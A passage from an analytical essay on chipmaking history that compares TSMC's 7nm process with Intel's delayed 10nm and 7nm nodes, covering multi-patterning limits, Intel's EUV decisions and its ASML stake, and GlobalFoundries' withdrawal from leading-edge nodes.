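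An announcement of volume production is weak evidence that a company is making chips in large numbers, and Intel also said it was "shipping" 10nm chips in April 2018. MacRumors reported in *TSMC Ramps Up Production of 7nm Chips Ahead of 2018 iPhones* (2018) that TSMC's new chief executive, C.C. Wei, was still trying in June to dispel speculation that the 7nm ramp was going slowly. The iPhones Apple launched that September showed that TSMC was producing in volume, because all of them contained a 7nm A12 chip. *Intel on the Brink of Death* (Patel, Doug and Xie, 2024) puts TSMC's 7nm sales at over 500,000 wafers before Intel's 10nm reached volume production.

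TSMC also kept to its own schedule. Semiconductor Engineering's *10nm Versus 7nm*, written before either process was on the market, projected that TSMC would ship 7nm in 2018 and that Intel would move into 10nm production by mid-2017. TSMC started risk production (early wafers run before the process is fully proven) in April 2017 and volume production a year later.

### The threshold between 40nm and 36nm

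For wires at a 40nm pitch, double patterning needs mandrels at 80nm, about the practical limit of a single DUV exposure. Wires at a 36nm pitch would need mandrels at 72nm, which is at the physical limit and too fine for a factory to print. Since TSMC printed some of its looser layers at 76nm in one exposure, double patterning might have worked for wires at a 38nm pitch, but not 36nm.

A pitch only 10 per cent tighter therefore required a different process. Engineers had expected this for years. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Lithography* (2011) warned that once one round of pitch doubling reached its limit, factories would have to repeat it, making production more complex, slower and more expensive.

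Quadruple patterning makes the exposure easier. For wires spaced 36nm apart, the mandrels can sit 144nm apart, which a DUV machine prints easily. The harder steps are depositing and etching the films, where errors from two rounds of spacers add up, and making the cuts. When the Belgian research centre imec studied quadruple patterning at pitches of 18nm to 24nm, it specified features 7nm wide that varied by no more than 0.5nm, according to Semiconductor Digest. That is about the size of one repeating unit of the silicon crystal. Intel's wires were wider and its tolerances looser, but it had to meet them in mass production.

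Most of this effort comes with adding a second round of spacers, however far the pitch is then reduced. The second round can in practice bring the pitch down to about 30nm, but Intel used less than half of the extra reduction that this allows. It even used quadruple patterning for a wiring layer at 40nm, a pitch that TSMC produced with double patterning. TSMC had five double-patterned wiring layers, which required five spacer depositions. Intel had two quadruple-patterned layers and four double-patterned ones, which required eight.

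Quadruple patterning also restricts the designer. McLellan (2018), in *GLOBALFOUNDRIES 7nm*, explains why GlobalFoundries, another foundry, also stopped at 40nm. With quadruple patterning, all the wires in a layer would have had to run in one direction and have one fixed width. A foundry's customers want narrow wires in some places and wide ones in others, for instance to carry a fast signal off the chip. According to WikiChip's *IEDM 2017*, keeping this flexibility left GlobalFoundries with wiring that was less than ideal in many situations, while Intel could connect its cells better by accepting tighter restrictions. Intel could impose those restrictions on its own designers because it designed nearly everything it made.

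WikiChip Fuse reports that TSMC held its wires at 40nm to stay with double patterning. A foundry had good commercial reasons to do that even if quadruple patterning had worked perfectly. This weakens the case that TSMC foresaw Intel's yield problems, and TSMC may have avoided them partly by luck.

TSMC took the risk of quadruple patterning only in its fins, which suit the method better than wires do, while Intel took it in both. Mistry's 2017 slides advertised Intel's 10nm as the world's first use of self-aligned quadruple patterning, which was wrong unless he meant the wires of a processor. Memory manufacturers had already used the method in mass production, according to Semiconductor Digest. James, of the firm Siliconics, also found quadruple-patterned fins in a teardown of the A11, the 10nm processor TSMC made for Apple's 2017 iPhones. Their pitch was about 33nm. TSMC reduced it to 30nm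 at 7nm, compared with 34nm for Intel's fins.

### Smaller steps

Jones described "two schools of thought" in 2018. Intel brought out new processes rarely and shrank them a lot each time, while TSMC and Samsung brought them out more often with smaller shrinks. TSMC's sequence looked like this:

| Process | Volume production | Density gain | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10nm | Early 2017 | About 2× over 16nm | Quadruple-patterned fins, metal pitch from 64nm to 42nm |
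| 7nm | April 2018 | 1.6× over 10nm | Tighter fins and gates, cobalt contacts |
| 7nm+ | Second quarter of 2019 | 1.2× over 7nm | EUV on four layers |
| 5nm | 2020 | 1.8× over 7nm | EUV on many layers, new channel material |

The gain at 10nm is calculated from WikiChip's figures for 7nm, which is 3.3 times as dense as 16nm and 1.6 times as dense as 10nm. Over the two steps from 16nm to 7nm, TSMC therefore increased density by more than Intel attempted in one step at 10nm (3.3-fold against 2.7-fold), although TSMC started from a less dense process.

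The two-stage approach is easiest to see in the wiring. Most of the reduction in metal pitch came at 10nm, and at 7nm the pitch shrank by only 2nm. Engineers therefore already knew how to make the wires while they were tightening the gates and fins and learning to use cobalt contacts. In its annual report for 2017, TSMC said that more than 95 per cent of the tools for 7nm were compatible with 10nm and that it therefore expected yields to rise very quickly. Krzanich put the figure for neighbouring Intel nodes at about 80 per cent.

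TSMC used 10nm largely to prepare for 7nm. WikiChip's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* (2019) reports that, apart from a few lead customers, most customers skipped 10nm and went straight from 16nm to 7nm. TSMC said that defect density fell faster at 7nm than at any of its earlier nodes, and credited what it had learned at 10nm. Intel had no such intermediate process and went directly from double-patterned wires at 52nm to quadruple-patterned wires at 36nm.

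TSMC introduced EUV in the same way. Its first 7nm process did not use EUV. The 7nm+ version used it on four layers, which let TSMC test the new machines in production, and by mid-2019 TSMC said the yield was similar to that of the original process. Customers had to redraw their designs to use 7nm+, or they could move to N7P, an improved DUV version that kept the original design rules. If the EUV machines had failed, TSMC would have lost a 20 per cent gain in density and kept selling 7nm chips. TSMC later drew on its experience with 7nm+ and 5nm to develop N6, which replaced some of 7nm's DUV layers with EUV and still worked with 7nm designs.

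When a company introduces five new techniques on one node, a single late one holds up the other four. If the company spreads them over three nodes, a late technique holds up one or two others at most, and the company has something to sell in the meantime. Faults are also easier to trace, because two new techniques form only one pair that could interfere with each other, while five form ten. Spreading the techniques out doesn't by itself make all five more likely to be ready on time, since they all still have to work in the end.

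The drawback of small steps is that each process needs its own development and testing, and customers who want every improvement have to redesign their chips more often. TSMC's steps were not always small. Its 5nm process combined extensive use of EUV with a new channel material, which WikiChip believes to be silicon-germanium, and raised density by about as much as an ordinary full node. By then, though, TSMC had been running EUV machines in production for about a year.

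TSMC faced the same physical difficulty as Intel, but it affected the dimensions of TSMC's chips rather than its schedule. The minimum metal pitch fell from 64nm to 42nm, then only to 40nm. It shrank substantially again only with EUV, to an estimated 30nm at the 5nm node. For one generation, TSMC accepted that the wires would hardly shrink and sought other ways to increase density.

### Phone chips as first products

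The first 7nm products were phone processors, Apple's A12 and the Kirin 980 for the Chinese company Huawei, according to Zhang (2020) in *Taiwan Chipmaker TSMC Reaches 1 Billion 7-Nanometer Wafer Milestone*.

Phone chips suit a young process because they are small enough to tolerate a high defect density. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, another early 7nm product, measures about 8.5mm by 8.5mm, or 0.72 square centimetres, so almost half of them would work even at one defect per square centimetre. Phones also run on batteries, so their makers care more about power consumption and size than about the highest clock speed, and copper wires at a 40nm pitch were good enough for phone chips.

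Phones sell in enormous numbers, and making that many chips helps a manufacturer learn. TSMC says in *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) that the more chips it makes, the more it learns about where defects occur. It has an interest in saying so, since size is its main selling point, but rare faults do show up only in large samples. TSMC passed a billion working 7nm chips in July 2020. Intel made so few Cannon Lake processors that it had far less to learn from, and because yields were low, it had little reason to make more.

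Apple's yearly schedule probably mattered too. A new iPhone comes out every autumn, and a process that is six months late can miss a generation of phones. A foundry with such a customer has reason to set the date first and then choose a density it can reach in time. Intel's managers could let the date slip because Intel was its own customer and its 14nm chips were still selling well. Apple had also bought A11 chips made on TSMC's 10nm process, which helped pay for the node TSMC used as practice for 7nm.

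Customers used TSMC's 7nm process for phone chips and for many other kinds. At a 2018 event, TSMC said it expected more than 50 finished 7nm designs by the end of the year, about a third of them for phones and two thirds for high-performance computing, according to Cadence. TSMC's annual report for 2018 reports more than 40, including graphics processors, central processors and chips for game consoles. The number of designs doesn't show how much of the production was for phones, because one iPhone chip can fill more wafers than the chips of many small customers combined.

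### How far the comparison holds

Chip size cannot explain Cannon Lake's limited release. The most obvious objection to comparing the two companies is that TSMC began with easy chips while Intel needed to make large and fast ones, but Cannon Lake measured only 70.5 square millimetres, about the same as the Snapdragon 855 at roughly 72. In the same year, TSMC mass-produced 7nm phone chips of this size, while Intel sold one laptop processor with its graphics switched off. The Snapdragon 855 has 6.7 billion transistors, or about 93 million per square millimetre, an average raised by its memory, which is denser than logic.

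The evidence is weaker for large chips. Intel's main business was in servers, and a process that was good enough for phones in 2018 might have been useless for a large Intel server chip. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, moved its server processors to TSMC's 7nm in August 2019, but it built each one from several small 7nm chips and made the part that handles input and output on an older GlobalFoundries process. TSMC was certainly making some large chips by then, because in 2019 it had started to report defect densities separately for chips of 250 square millimetres or more. But nobody outside the two companies can say what yield a large Intel server processor would have had on TSMC's process.

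Speed is a stronger objection to the comparison than size, because Intel wanted processors that ran at up to 5GHz. TSMC also offered faster cells at 7nm, with a gate pitch of 64nm and a height of 300nm. Qualcomm measured 10 to 13 per cent more drive current in them, but their density is only about 65 million transistors per square millimetre. AMD used TSMC's 7nm process for desktop processors that went on sale in July 2019, two months before the first Ice Lake laptops, so the process could serve that market within 15 months, though it still may not have met Intel's original targets. But on the April 2018 call, Krzanich told analysts that the 10nm transistors worked, that their performance was in line and that the remaining problems were defects and cost. If he was right, speed mattered mainly because Intel had chosen materials that were harder to work with in order to achieve it.

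The comparison narrows down the possible causes of Intel's delay. Both companies used quadruple-patterned fins and cobalt contacts without EUV, and TSMC got them to work by 2018, so these are unlikely to have caused a three-year delay on their own. Intel's other new techniques were the quadruple-patterned wires, the cobalt wires, the contact over active gate and the single dummy gate, though Samsung was already using something close to the single dummy gate. One comparison can't separate the effects of the other three. A technique that worked at TSMC could also still have failed at Intel, where different people ran it on different equipment.

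This also supports the claim that Intel's target was not too ambitious. The forum post overstates part of its evidence by crediting TSMC with a gate pitch of 54nm, the same as Intel's, when the chips TSMC sold had 57nm. But TSMC still reached nine tenths of Intel's density by April 2018 with DUV alone, so the density Intel wanted was close to what the industry could achieve at the time. The post also argues that Intel could have reached up to 120 million transistors per square millimetre by pushing its fins and wires as TSMC did. The fins alone would have brought much of that gain, since TSMC's 30nm fin pitch would have cut the height of Intel's cell from 272nm to 240nm and raised its density to about 114 million.

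Intel's method of reaching that density was too ambitious. Krzanich told analysts on the same call that 10 per cent could make a lot of difference. He was comparing Intel's density target of 2.7 with the 2.4 he quoted for 14nm, but there is no particular threshold between those figures. His remark applies much better to the spacing of the wires, where a 10 per cent difference took Intel past the limit of double patterning.

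## Intel's wait for EUV and the delay of its 7nm process

Wires at a 36nm pitch are too fine for double patterning, but an EUV machine can in principle print them in a single exposure. Many accounts of Intel's decline therefore blame its decision to make 10nm chips without EUV. Yet Intel had backed the technology from the start. It helped form the first EUV consortium in 1997, and in April 2002 it placed the industry's first order for a trial production machine, which ASML (2002) planned to deliver in the second half of 2005.

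EUV then fell far behind schedule. Chipmakers had once hoped to use it at the 65nm node, which Intel reached in 2005 with DUV. When Intel was preparing its first 32nm chips, its lithography specialist Sam Sivakumar thought there was a 50% chance the company would use EUV for the node it planned for 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Fellow Gunshy About EUV Future*. That node became 14nm, and Intel used DUV for it too.

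### The stake in ASML

In July 2012 Intel agreed to put about $4.1 billion into ASML, hoping to bring new lithography machines forward by up to two years. People often cite this sum as Intel's bet on EUV, but the breakdown in Intel (2012) gives a different picture:

| | Phase for larger wafers | Phase for EUV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | $680 million | $340 million | $1.0 billion |
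| ASML shares | $2.1 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.1 billion |

Intel spent three quarters of the money on a 15 per cent stake in ASML, which it could later sell. Two thirds of the research funding went towards machines for wafers 450mm across instead of 300mm. Krzanich, then Intel's chief operating officer, expected the larger wafers to cut the cost of a chip by 30 to 40 per cent. Only $340 million, 8 per cent of the total, went towards EUV research, spread over five years.

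The deal gave Intel no exclusive right to the results. ASML's chief executive said at the time that the investment would benefit every chipmaker, and ASML (2012) lists Samsung among the three customers in the same programme.

Intel had EUV machines for years before it used them in volume production, which began with the process it first called 7nm. *EUV Progress Toward HVM Readiness*, a 2016 conference paper by Turkot, Carson and colleagues at Intel, reports months of data from EUV machines running in the company's factory. ASML (2015) had also announced an order for at least 15 more from a large American customer that already had some. Analysts took the buyer to be Intel, according to *ASML to sell 15 next-generation systems to U.S. chipmaker* (Sterling, 2015), and at the list price of €95 million each the order was worth about €1.4 billion. The popular account that Intel paid for EUV and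 then refused to buy it is therefore wrong. It appears in a passage from The Verge, quoted in the forum thread *What happened to Intel?*, which says Intel decided "not to order the pricey machines" while TSMC and Samsung did.

### What Intel knew when it fixed the design

A chipmaker has to choose its lithography long before it ships a chip, because designers cannot finish a processor until the process's design rules are settled. These rules set the minimum widths, spacings and permitted shapes. eeNews Europe's *Intel* reports that Sivakumar, by then Intel's director of lithography, told a conference in February 2011 that EUV was late for the design-rule stage of 10nm. The rules could suit EUV or DUV, but not both. Intel had reportedly started writing them for DUV and planned to freeze them in the first quarter of 2013. Sivakumar said EUV still had a good chance if toolmakers shipped production-worthy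 machines by the second half of 2012.

According to Lammers's *EUV Remains Elusive*, ASML needed a 250-watt light source to process 125 wafers an hour, roughly ten times as powerful as the one it had in 2012.

Borodovsky, Intel's head of advanced lithography, thought even a 250-watt EUV source would be too weak. In *EUV Lithography at Insertion and Beyond* (2012), he calculated the power required from the accuracy Intel needed. He allowed the edge of a feature to be 5nm out of place. Misalignment between masks would account for 2nm, leaving 3nm for random variation in the print, much of it due to the small number of photons in EUV light. Keeping the variation that low required a dose of more than 60 millijoules per square centimetre. Delivering that dose to 100 wafers an hour would take about 1,000 watts, roughly forty times the power of existing sources. He didn't expect incremental improvements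 to reach that power within the next several years.

His requirement was probably too strict. By 2016, Turkot and colleagues put the power needed for mass production at 250 watts. But even a 250-watt source didn't exist in early 2013, when Intel had to freeze its rules, so Intel would have made the same decision with either figure.

Borodovsky also warned in his slides that cutting the wires with DUV instead of EUV would reduce yield, which is the problem Krzanich reported six years later. For wires at a 40nm pitch, he counted one DUV mask for the lines and four for the cuts, whereas a single EUV mask could make all the cuts. He then drew what happens when some of the four cut exposures land 5 to 7nm off target. At this pitch the gap between two wires is 20nm, so a cut that ends in the middle of the gap has only 10nm to spare before it damages the neighbouring wire. Misalignment alone could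 use up more than half of that margin, and errors in focus and dose could use up the rest.

Others at Intel were more confident. In September 2012 Bohr said quadruple patterning would work for some 10nm layers and was "still economical", according to EE Times' *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips*. Asked about the ASML stake, he said EUV was very important to Intel but that the company was pursuing "multiple paths". Two years later, when 14nm was already late, Krzanich told investors, "We know we can get through 10nm without EUV", as Wccftech's *Intel Confirms That EUV Lithography Will Not Be Used in 10nm Production* (2014) reports. eeNews Europe's *EUV not needed at 10 or 7nm, says Intel* reports that Bohr believed even 7nm was possible without it. The article adds that chipmakers in general didn't expect EUV in time for 10nm.

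No company had EUV ready for mass production in 2016, so Intel was right to plan a process due that year without it. Its mistake was to assume that quadruple patterning would be ready because EUV would not be.

### Would EUV have saved 10nm?

Nenni, in *Intel vs TSMC in Risk Taking*, a discussion on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, gives the usual account in a sentence: Intel "risked doing 10/7nm without EUV and failed badly". For the lack of EUV to explain both the delay and the loss of Intel's lead, four things would have to be true:

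1. Multi-patterning caused the defects that held up 10nm.
2. EUV would have replaced enough of the multi-patterning to prevent them.
3. Intel could have had EUV working in mass production before 2019, when 10nm actually reached volume.
4. TSMC overtook Intel because it used EUV.

Intel's own explanation supports the claim about multi-patterning, although outsiders cannot rule out cobalt or the contact over active gate.

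Whether EUV would have replaced enough of it is less certain, because Intel never planned to use EUV for everything. In 2011 Sivakumar wanted to use EUV for the cuts and keep making the lines with DUV and spacers. That would have helped a great deal with the features that took up to six exposures. But Intel would still have needed the second round of spacers, the cobalt and the new contacts. If those were the main source of trouble, EUV used this way would not have fixed it.

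Turkot and colleagues report that Intel's pilot line made 14nm wafers using EUV for the cuts and the holes between wiring layers, and that yields were about the same as for wafers made entirely with DUV. EUV therefore matched a DUV process that Intel had already been refining for years. The comparison favors DUV, since 14nm needs less multi-patterning than 10nm, and EUV's advantage should grow with the number of masks it replaces.

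The dates are a bigger problem for the argument. Intel's 10nm was due in the second half of 2016. At the start of that year, the EUV machine on Intel's pilot line ran at 80 watts and was available about 70 per cent of the time. ASML had just demonstrated 200 watts. Particles falling on the masks measurably lowered the yield, and nobody had a protective film that could withstand a 250-watt source.

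The machines were also slow. Until about then they processed around 500 wafers a day, according to AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time*, while a DUV machine could process 175 to 275 an hour, or at least 4,200 a day. Even if each EUV exposure replaced four DUV exposures, an EUV machine would have replaced 2,000 DUV exposures a day, less than half of one DUV machine's output. In mid-2017 the machines were available just over 75 per cent of the time, according to Intel data reported by Turkot (2017), and the light source was still the main cause of downtime.

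Samsung was the first to put EUV into a 7nm process, in October 2018, according to TechPowerUp. The two histories line up like this:

| Date | EUV | Intel's 10nm |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About a tenth of the 250 watts needed | Intel plans production for 2015 |
| Early 2013 | Still too dim for production | Intel due to freeze the design rules |
| Early 2016 | 80 watts and 70 per cent availability at Intel | Launch already moved to late 2017 |
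| Mid-2017 | Availability just above 75 per cent at Intel | Intel says it is on track |
| October 2018 | Samsung starts its EUV process | Volume production moved to 2019 |
| Second quarter of 2019 | TSMC uses EUV on four layers | Intel prepares Ice Lake |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV on many layers | Ice Lake on sale in laptops |

Using EUV would probably not have brought Intel's 10nm process to volume much sooner. Intel had frozen its 14nm design rules by February 2011, about three years before production, and it planned a similar interval for 10nm. If it had waited for the pilot-line results of early 2016 before committing 10nm to EUV, production would have begun in 2019, the year the DUV version reached volume. If it had instead written the rules for EUV in 2013, before the machines were ready, it would have had a finished design that it could not mass-produce until about the end of 2018. A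 participant in Nenni's thread reaches a similar conclusion from TSMC's dates, writing that 10nm with EUV would have been "just as if not more late".

Intel, as ASML's largest backer, might have got EUV working some months sooner by committing more money to it, since large early orders do speed up a supplier, but it is hard to see how this could have saved two years. The light source had to become ten times as powerful, and it was still short of that in 2016, after four years of extra funding from three of ASML's customers.

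The claim about TSMC also fails, because TSMC had already overtaken Intel with its DUV-only 7nm process before EUV helped it extend its lead at 5nm. Another participant in the thread calls the lack of EUV a "red herring" for this reason. If Intel had wanted to avoid quadruple-patterned wires in 2013, it could have loosened their pitch to 40nm, as TSMC did, without waiting for EUV.

### The missing fallback

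Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, told The Verge that the company's approach to EUV had been a fundamental mistake (Patel, 2022, *Pat Gelsinger came back to turn Intel around*). He said that Intel had been "betting against it" and asked, "How stupid could we be?"

Those remarks have been quoted much more widely than the rest of his answer. Gelsinger also said that going without EUV "might have been a good decision when we did it", but quadruple patterning then fell behind schedule and Intel had nothing to replace it with. He said Intel should at least have run an EUV programme in parallel. The dates support his account. Gelsinger was running VMware when Intel made these choices and, as a new chief executive, had an interest in blaming his predecessors, but on this point he was more generous to them than critics usually are.

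A fallback becomes more valuable as the main plan becomes less likely to succeed. Suppose that in 2013 quadruple patterning had a 70 per cent chance of being ready by 2016 and EUV had a 10 per cent chance. Pursuing both would have raised the chance that at least one was ready from 70 to 73 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.9), which hardly justifies a second development programme. Now suppose that in 2016 each had a 50 per cent chance of being ready by the end of 2018. Pursuing both would then have raised the chance from 50 to 75 per cent. These figures are invented and treat the two chances as independent, but they show how relying on quadruple patterning alone could be sensible in 2013 and a serious error three years later.

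According to DV Hardware's *Intel switched to plan B for 7nm production without EUV* (2016), Intel planned a DUV version of 7nm as a fallback in case EUV was late again. The fallback would have relied on more multi-patterning, which had already delayed 10nm by a year. This plan fits Gelsinger's description better than the original decision does.

Intel may have waited for EUV partly because of the equipment it already owned. The company reused most of its tools from one node to the next, which saved money and favoured methods that those tools could handle. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger* from February 2022, Gelsinger said that this habit had led to bad choices. By his account, Intel's engineers knew how to do quadruple patterning and saw no need for "that crazy EUV stuff".

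Intel could have afforded a second programme. Its share buybacks from 2016 to 2019 totalled $27.3 billion, according to a participant in Nenni's thread. Fifteen more EUV machines at the 2015 list price would have cost about $1.5 billion, less than 6 per cent of the amount spent on buybacks.

Redrawing the chips would have been harder, because the design rules could suit only one kind of lithography. An EUV version of 10nm needed new rules, and Intel's designers would have had to adapt every processor to them. TSMC's customers faced the same problem with 7nm+. In *What happened to Intel?*, a contributor recalls an interview in which Ann Kelleher, Intel's head of technology development, said that not preparing 10nm for such a conversion was one of the company's biggest failings. This account is second-hand, but it matches what Sivakumar said in 2011 about having to choose one kind of lithography.

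A parallel EUV programme begun in 2015 or 2016 would probably not have made the first 10nm laptops available sooner, because nobody had EUV in mass production before late 2018. It might have helped with the server processors that Intel couldn't ship until 2021. Intel would also have learned to run EUV in volume on a process whose other steps it already understood, as TSMC did with 7nm+, before relying on EUV for a whole new node.

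### Late again, with EUV

That node was 7nm, which Intel in 2019 planned to have in production in 2021. It would use EUV from the start and, according to TechPowerUp, have a quarter as many design rules. Intel also aimed for a smaller density gain than at 10nm. The plan addressed both causes Krzanich had given for the 10nm delay.

On 23 July 2020 Bob Swan, who had succeeded Krzanich as chief executive, told analysts that 7nm was 12 months behind schedule. Pressman (2020), in *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement*, reports that a defect left too few working chips for the process to be economical. Swan said that Intel had traced the cause and saw "no fundamental roadblocks". He now expected the first products in late 2022 or early 2023. If the problem persisted, Intel would make its chips in "our fabs or somebody else's", an unprecedented step for a company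 that had built its lead on its own factories. The shares fell 10 per cent in after-hours trading, although Intel had just reported quarterly revenue of $19.7 billion, up 20 per cent from a year earlier.

Investors had reason to discount the reassurance, because a company that has found the cause of a defect may still need a long time to fix it. Krzanich had also said in April 2018 that Intel understood its yield problems and had defined the improvements, as Shilov reported, but Ice Lake laptops did not go on sale for another 17 months.

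Intel later renamed the process Intel 4. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger About Intel’s Progress* from November 2023, Gelsinger said it was Intel's first EUV process and was in production. The first processor to use it, Meteor Lake, was due to launch the following month, about a year later than Swan had forecast and at least two years later than Intel had planned in 2019.

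The process may have been ready before Meteor Lake was. In October 2022 Gelsinger said that Intel's first EUV processes were going extremely well. Meteor Lake combines several small chips in one package, so a design or assembly problem could have delayed it even if the wafers were fine. Intel did end up outsourcing the graphics chip to TSMC, but it made the processor cores in its own factories.

Intel 4 never became a major node. Gelsinger said Intel hadn't really taken it to high volume and was saving high-volume production for Intel 3, a refined version with largely the same transistors and production steps. Intel first used the small Meteor Lake chip to reduce defects, and planned to make its large server processors, Granite Rapids and Sierra Forest, on Intel 3. TSMC had followed the same order, starting with phone chips.

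Intel 4 benefited from Intel's late start with EUV. Gelsinger acknowledged in February 2022 that TSMC and ASML had already worked through many of the early difficulties, and Intel could learn from ASML what other customers had found. He wanted Intel to be early the next time. Intel ordered ASML's next-generation EUV production machine in January 2022, according to ASML (2022). *Intel starts using ASML's High NA EUV technology to produce chips* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Intel was making chips with that technology by July 2026.

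If the lack of EUV had been Intel's only problem, its first process with EUV should have been roughly on time. The 7nm delay is therefore evidence that Intel had other problems, but it isn't conclusive, because Swan didn't say what the defect was. If the defect came from the EUV steps, the cause may have been Intel's inexperience with them, which resulted from waiting to adopt EUV. Late adoption would then explain the 7nm delay better than the 10nm one. If the defect had nothing to do with lithography, EUV explains neither delay very well.

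Intel changed more than the lithography between 10nm and Intel 4. According to a participant in Nenni's thread, Intel said that Intel 4 placed the holes between wiring layers on a fixed grid and matched the spacing of wires and gates, so designers no longer needed two versions of every cell. These changes removed complications that Intel had chosen to build into 10nm and could have avoided even with DUV.

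The 10nm delay may have caused some of the 7nm delay more directly, by occupying the people who had to get the next node working. Gelsinger said in 2023 that Intel had plenty of inventions ready while it was stalled, and that the "congestion" was in integrating them into a working process. One of his remedies was to use three separate teams, one for 10nm and its successor Intel 7, one for Intel 4 and 3, and one for 20A and 18A, so that trouble on one node would delay the others less.

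He found a similar pattern outside the factories. Sapphire Rapids, a server processor that Intel started designing around 2017, was also late. It introduced three major new interfaces at once, and Intel had prepared no backup for any of them. EUV cannot explain this delay, but a habit of combining several risky changes without a fallback would explain both this delay and that of the 10nm process.

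Intel was late with double-patterned wires at 14nm, quadruple patterning at 10nm and EUV at 7nm. The increasing difficulty of chipmaking doesn't alone explain these delays, and neither does the choice of light source, because TSMC brought a dense DUV process and two EUV processes into volume production between 2018 and 2020.

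## GlobalFoundries, Samsung and SMIC at the same technical step

TSMC got past the point where Intel got stuck, but its success does not show how hard that step was for other companies. Three other foundries attempted it under very different conditions. GlobalFoundries, an American company, was short of money. Samsung of South Korea had money and EUV machines. SMIC, China's largest foundry, could not buy EUV machines because of export controls.

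### Why GlobalFoundries stopped

GlobalFoundries dates from 2009, when Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government, took over AMD's factories. According to SemiWiki, it fell behind with its own 14nm process, abandoned it and licensed Samsung's. In 2015 it acquired IBM's chip division, whose researchers helped it start developing its own 7nm process. Shen (2016) reports in *Globalfoundries unveils plan for 7nm FinFET manufacturing* that the planned process would have more than twice the logic density of the previous generation and use DUV, with the option of EUV on some layers.

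GlobalFoundries' 7nm schedule slipped. *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) reports that the company had promised risk production for early 2018. In June 2018 it still expected to start ramping volume production later that year. But its customers were not going to finish their first designs until the fourth quarter, so volume production could hardly have started before 2019.

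On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries put the process on hold indefinitely. Chief executive Tom Caulfield said in the announcement (GlobalFoundries, 2018) that fewer customers were designing chips for the newest nodes and that most wanted to get more out of each generation. Gary Patton, the chief technology officer, told Moore in *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”* that research costs were rising with each node while the number of customers and the capacity they needed were falling.

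GlobalFoundries was too small to spread those costs. Its one leading-edge factory could process 60,000 wafers a month, and 14nm chips already filled that capacity. Shilov and Cutress estimated that more factory space and another node or two would cost $10 billion to $15 billion. Mubadala had already spent well over $20 billion on the company in ten years and wanted a profit.

Suppose a process costs $3 billion to develop and stays in use for four years. A foundry that makes 20,000 wafers a month has to recover about $3,100 of development cost from each wafer, while one that makes 100,000 a month has to recover about $600. The smaller foundry may be unable to match its rival's price even if its engineering is just as good. GlobalFoundries could not count on its largest customer for the extra volume, because AMD had designed its first 7nm product for TSMC.

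Patton insisted that technical problems had played no part in the decision, but he had reason to say so even if they had, since the company still had to sell its other processes. IBM sued GlobalFoundries in 2021 for $2.5 billion in damages, complaining that it had been late with 14nm and had then run into trouble with 10nm and 7nm, according to ITdaily's *IBM and GlobalFoundries bury legal hatchet*. GlobalFoundries replied that it had avoided "serious financial stress through the continued pursuit of a failing strategy", as quoted by The Stack. The two companies settled on confidential terms in January 2025, both satisfied according to IBM (2025), so no court ruled on which account was right.

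The financial explanation is still more convincing. GlobalFoundries had chosen the same 40nm wire pitch that TSMC was already using in volume production. GlobalFoundries' research spending also fell from $926 million in 2018 to $476 million in 2020, according to SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries $GFS IPO*, which is consistent with a decision to stop paying for new nodes. But the company never delivered a 7nm chip to customers, so nobody outside it knows what its yields would have been.

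GlobalFoundries' exit is weak evidence about Intel's problem, because GlobalFoundries never attempted the quadruple-patterned wires and Intel, with its record revenue, had enough money. Physical difficulty contributed to the exit indirectly, because finer patterns need more processing steps and more expensive machines. Whether a company can afford them depends on how many chips it sells.

### Fewer companies and more expensive factories

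GlobalFoundries had taken over the factories of AMD and IBM, as well as Chartered Semiconductor, the world's third-largest foundry when GlobalFoundries absorbed it in 2010. After GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7nm chips, three companies were still pursuing the most advanced nodes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*.

| Node | Companies at or near the leading edge |
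|---|---|
| 130nm, early 2000s | Roughly two dozen |
| 16nm and 14nm, mid-2010s | Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries |
| 10nm and 7nm, 2018 to 2019 | Intel, TSMC, Samsung |
| 2nm class, 2026 | Intel, TSMC, Samsung |

The 130nm figure is approximate because industry tallies differ on whether to count companies that shared a process or made only small volumes. SMIC is missing from the table because it started shipping 7nm chips around 2022, the year Samsung started 3nm production.

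The field had already shrunk from about two dozen companies to four before Intel's 10nm process was late, while Intel was still in the lead, so the 10nm step cannot have driven most of them out. The three that remained in 2018 were all still in the field in 2026, several nodes later, although Intel and Samsung had both struggled.

Factory costs help explain why fewer companies make the most advanced chips. In 2018, Shilov and Cutress estimated that an EUV-era factory would cost more than $10 billion, and a very large one more than $20 billion. GlobalFoundries (2021), which had by then abandoned nodes finer than 12nm, put the cost of its new Singapore factory at more than $4 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* reports a cost of about $44 billion for Samsung's campus in Taylor, Texas, where the company plans to make 2nm chips. That sum covers two factories, a packaging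 plant and a research centre. The projects differ in capacity as well as node, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast costs are rising.

Investment per dollar of sales is a better comparison. GlobalFoundries' *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2021) cites estimates by the research firm Gartner for the whole foundry market in 2020. Chips at 12nm and above brought in 73 per cent of revenue but took only 33 per cent of capital spending, so the finer nodes needed about five and a half times as much investment per dollar of sales. A single year exaggerates the difference, because foundries build factories before the sales arrive and the finer nodes were growing quickly. Still, the difference helps explain why GlobalFoundries preferred the older nodes.

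Rising costs can reduce the number of companies in an industry even if no company's engineering gets worse. Suppose the companies at one node can together earn $30 billion over its lifetime, before paying for development and factories. If taking part costs each company $5 billion, the market can support six of them, but at $10 billion each it can support only three. A larger market would support more companies at the same cost, so the number of companies is by itself a poor measure of physical difficulty.

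### Samsung had EUV first

Samsung could afford to stay at the leading edge because its foundry belongs to a division that also makes memory chips, and profits from memory have covered the foundry's losses.

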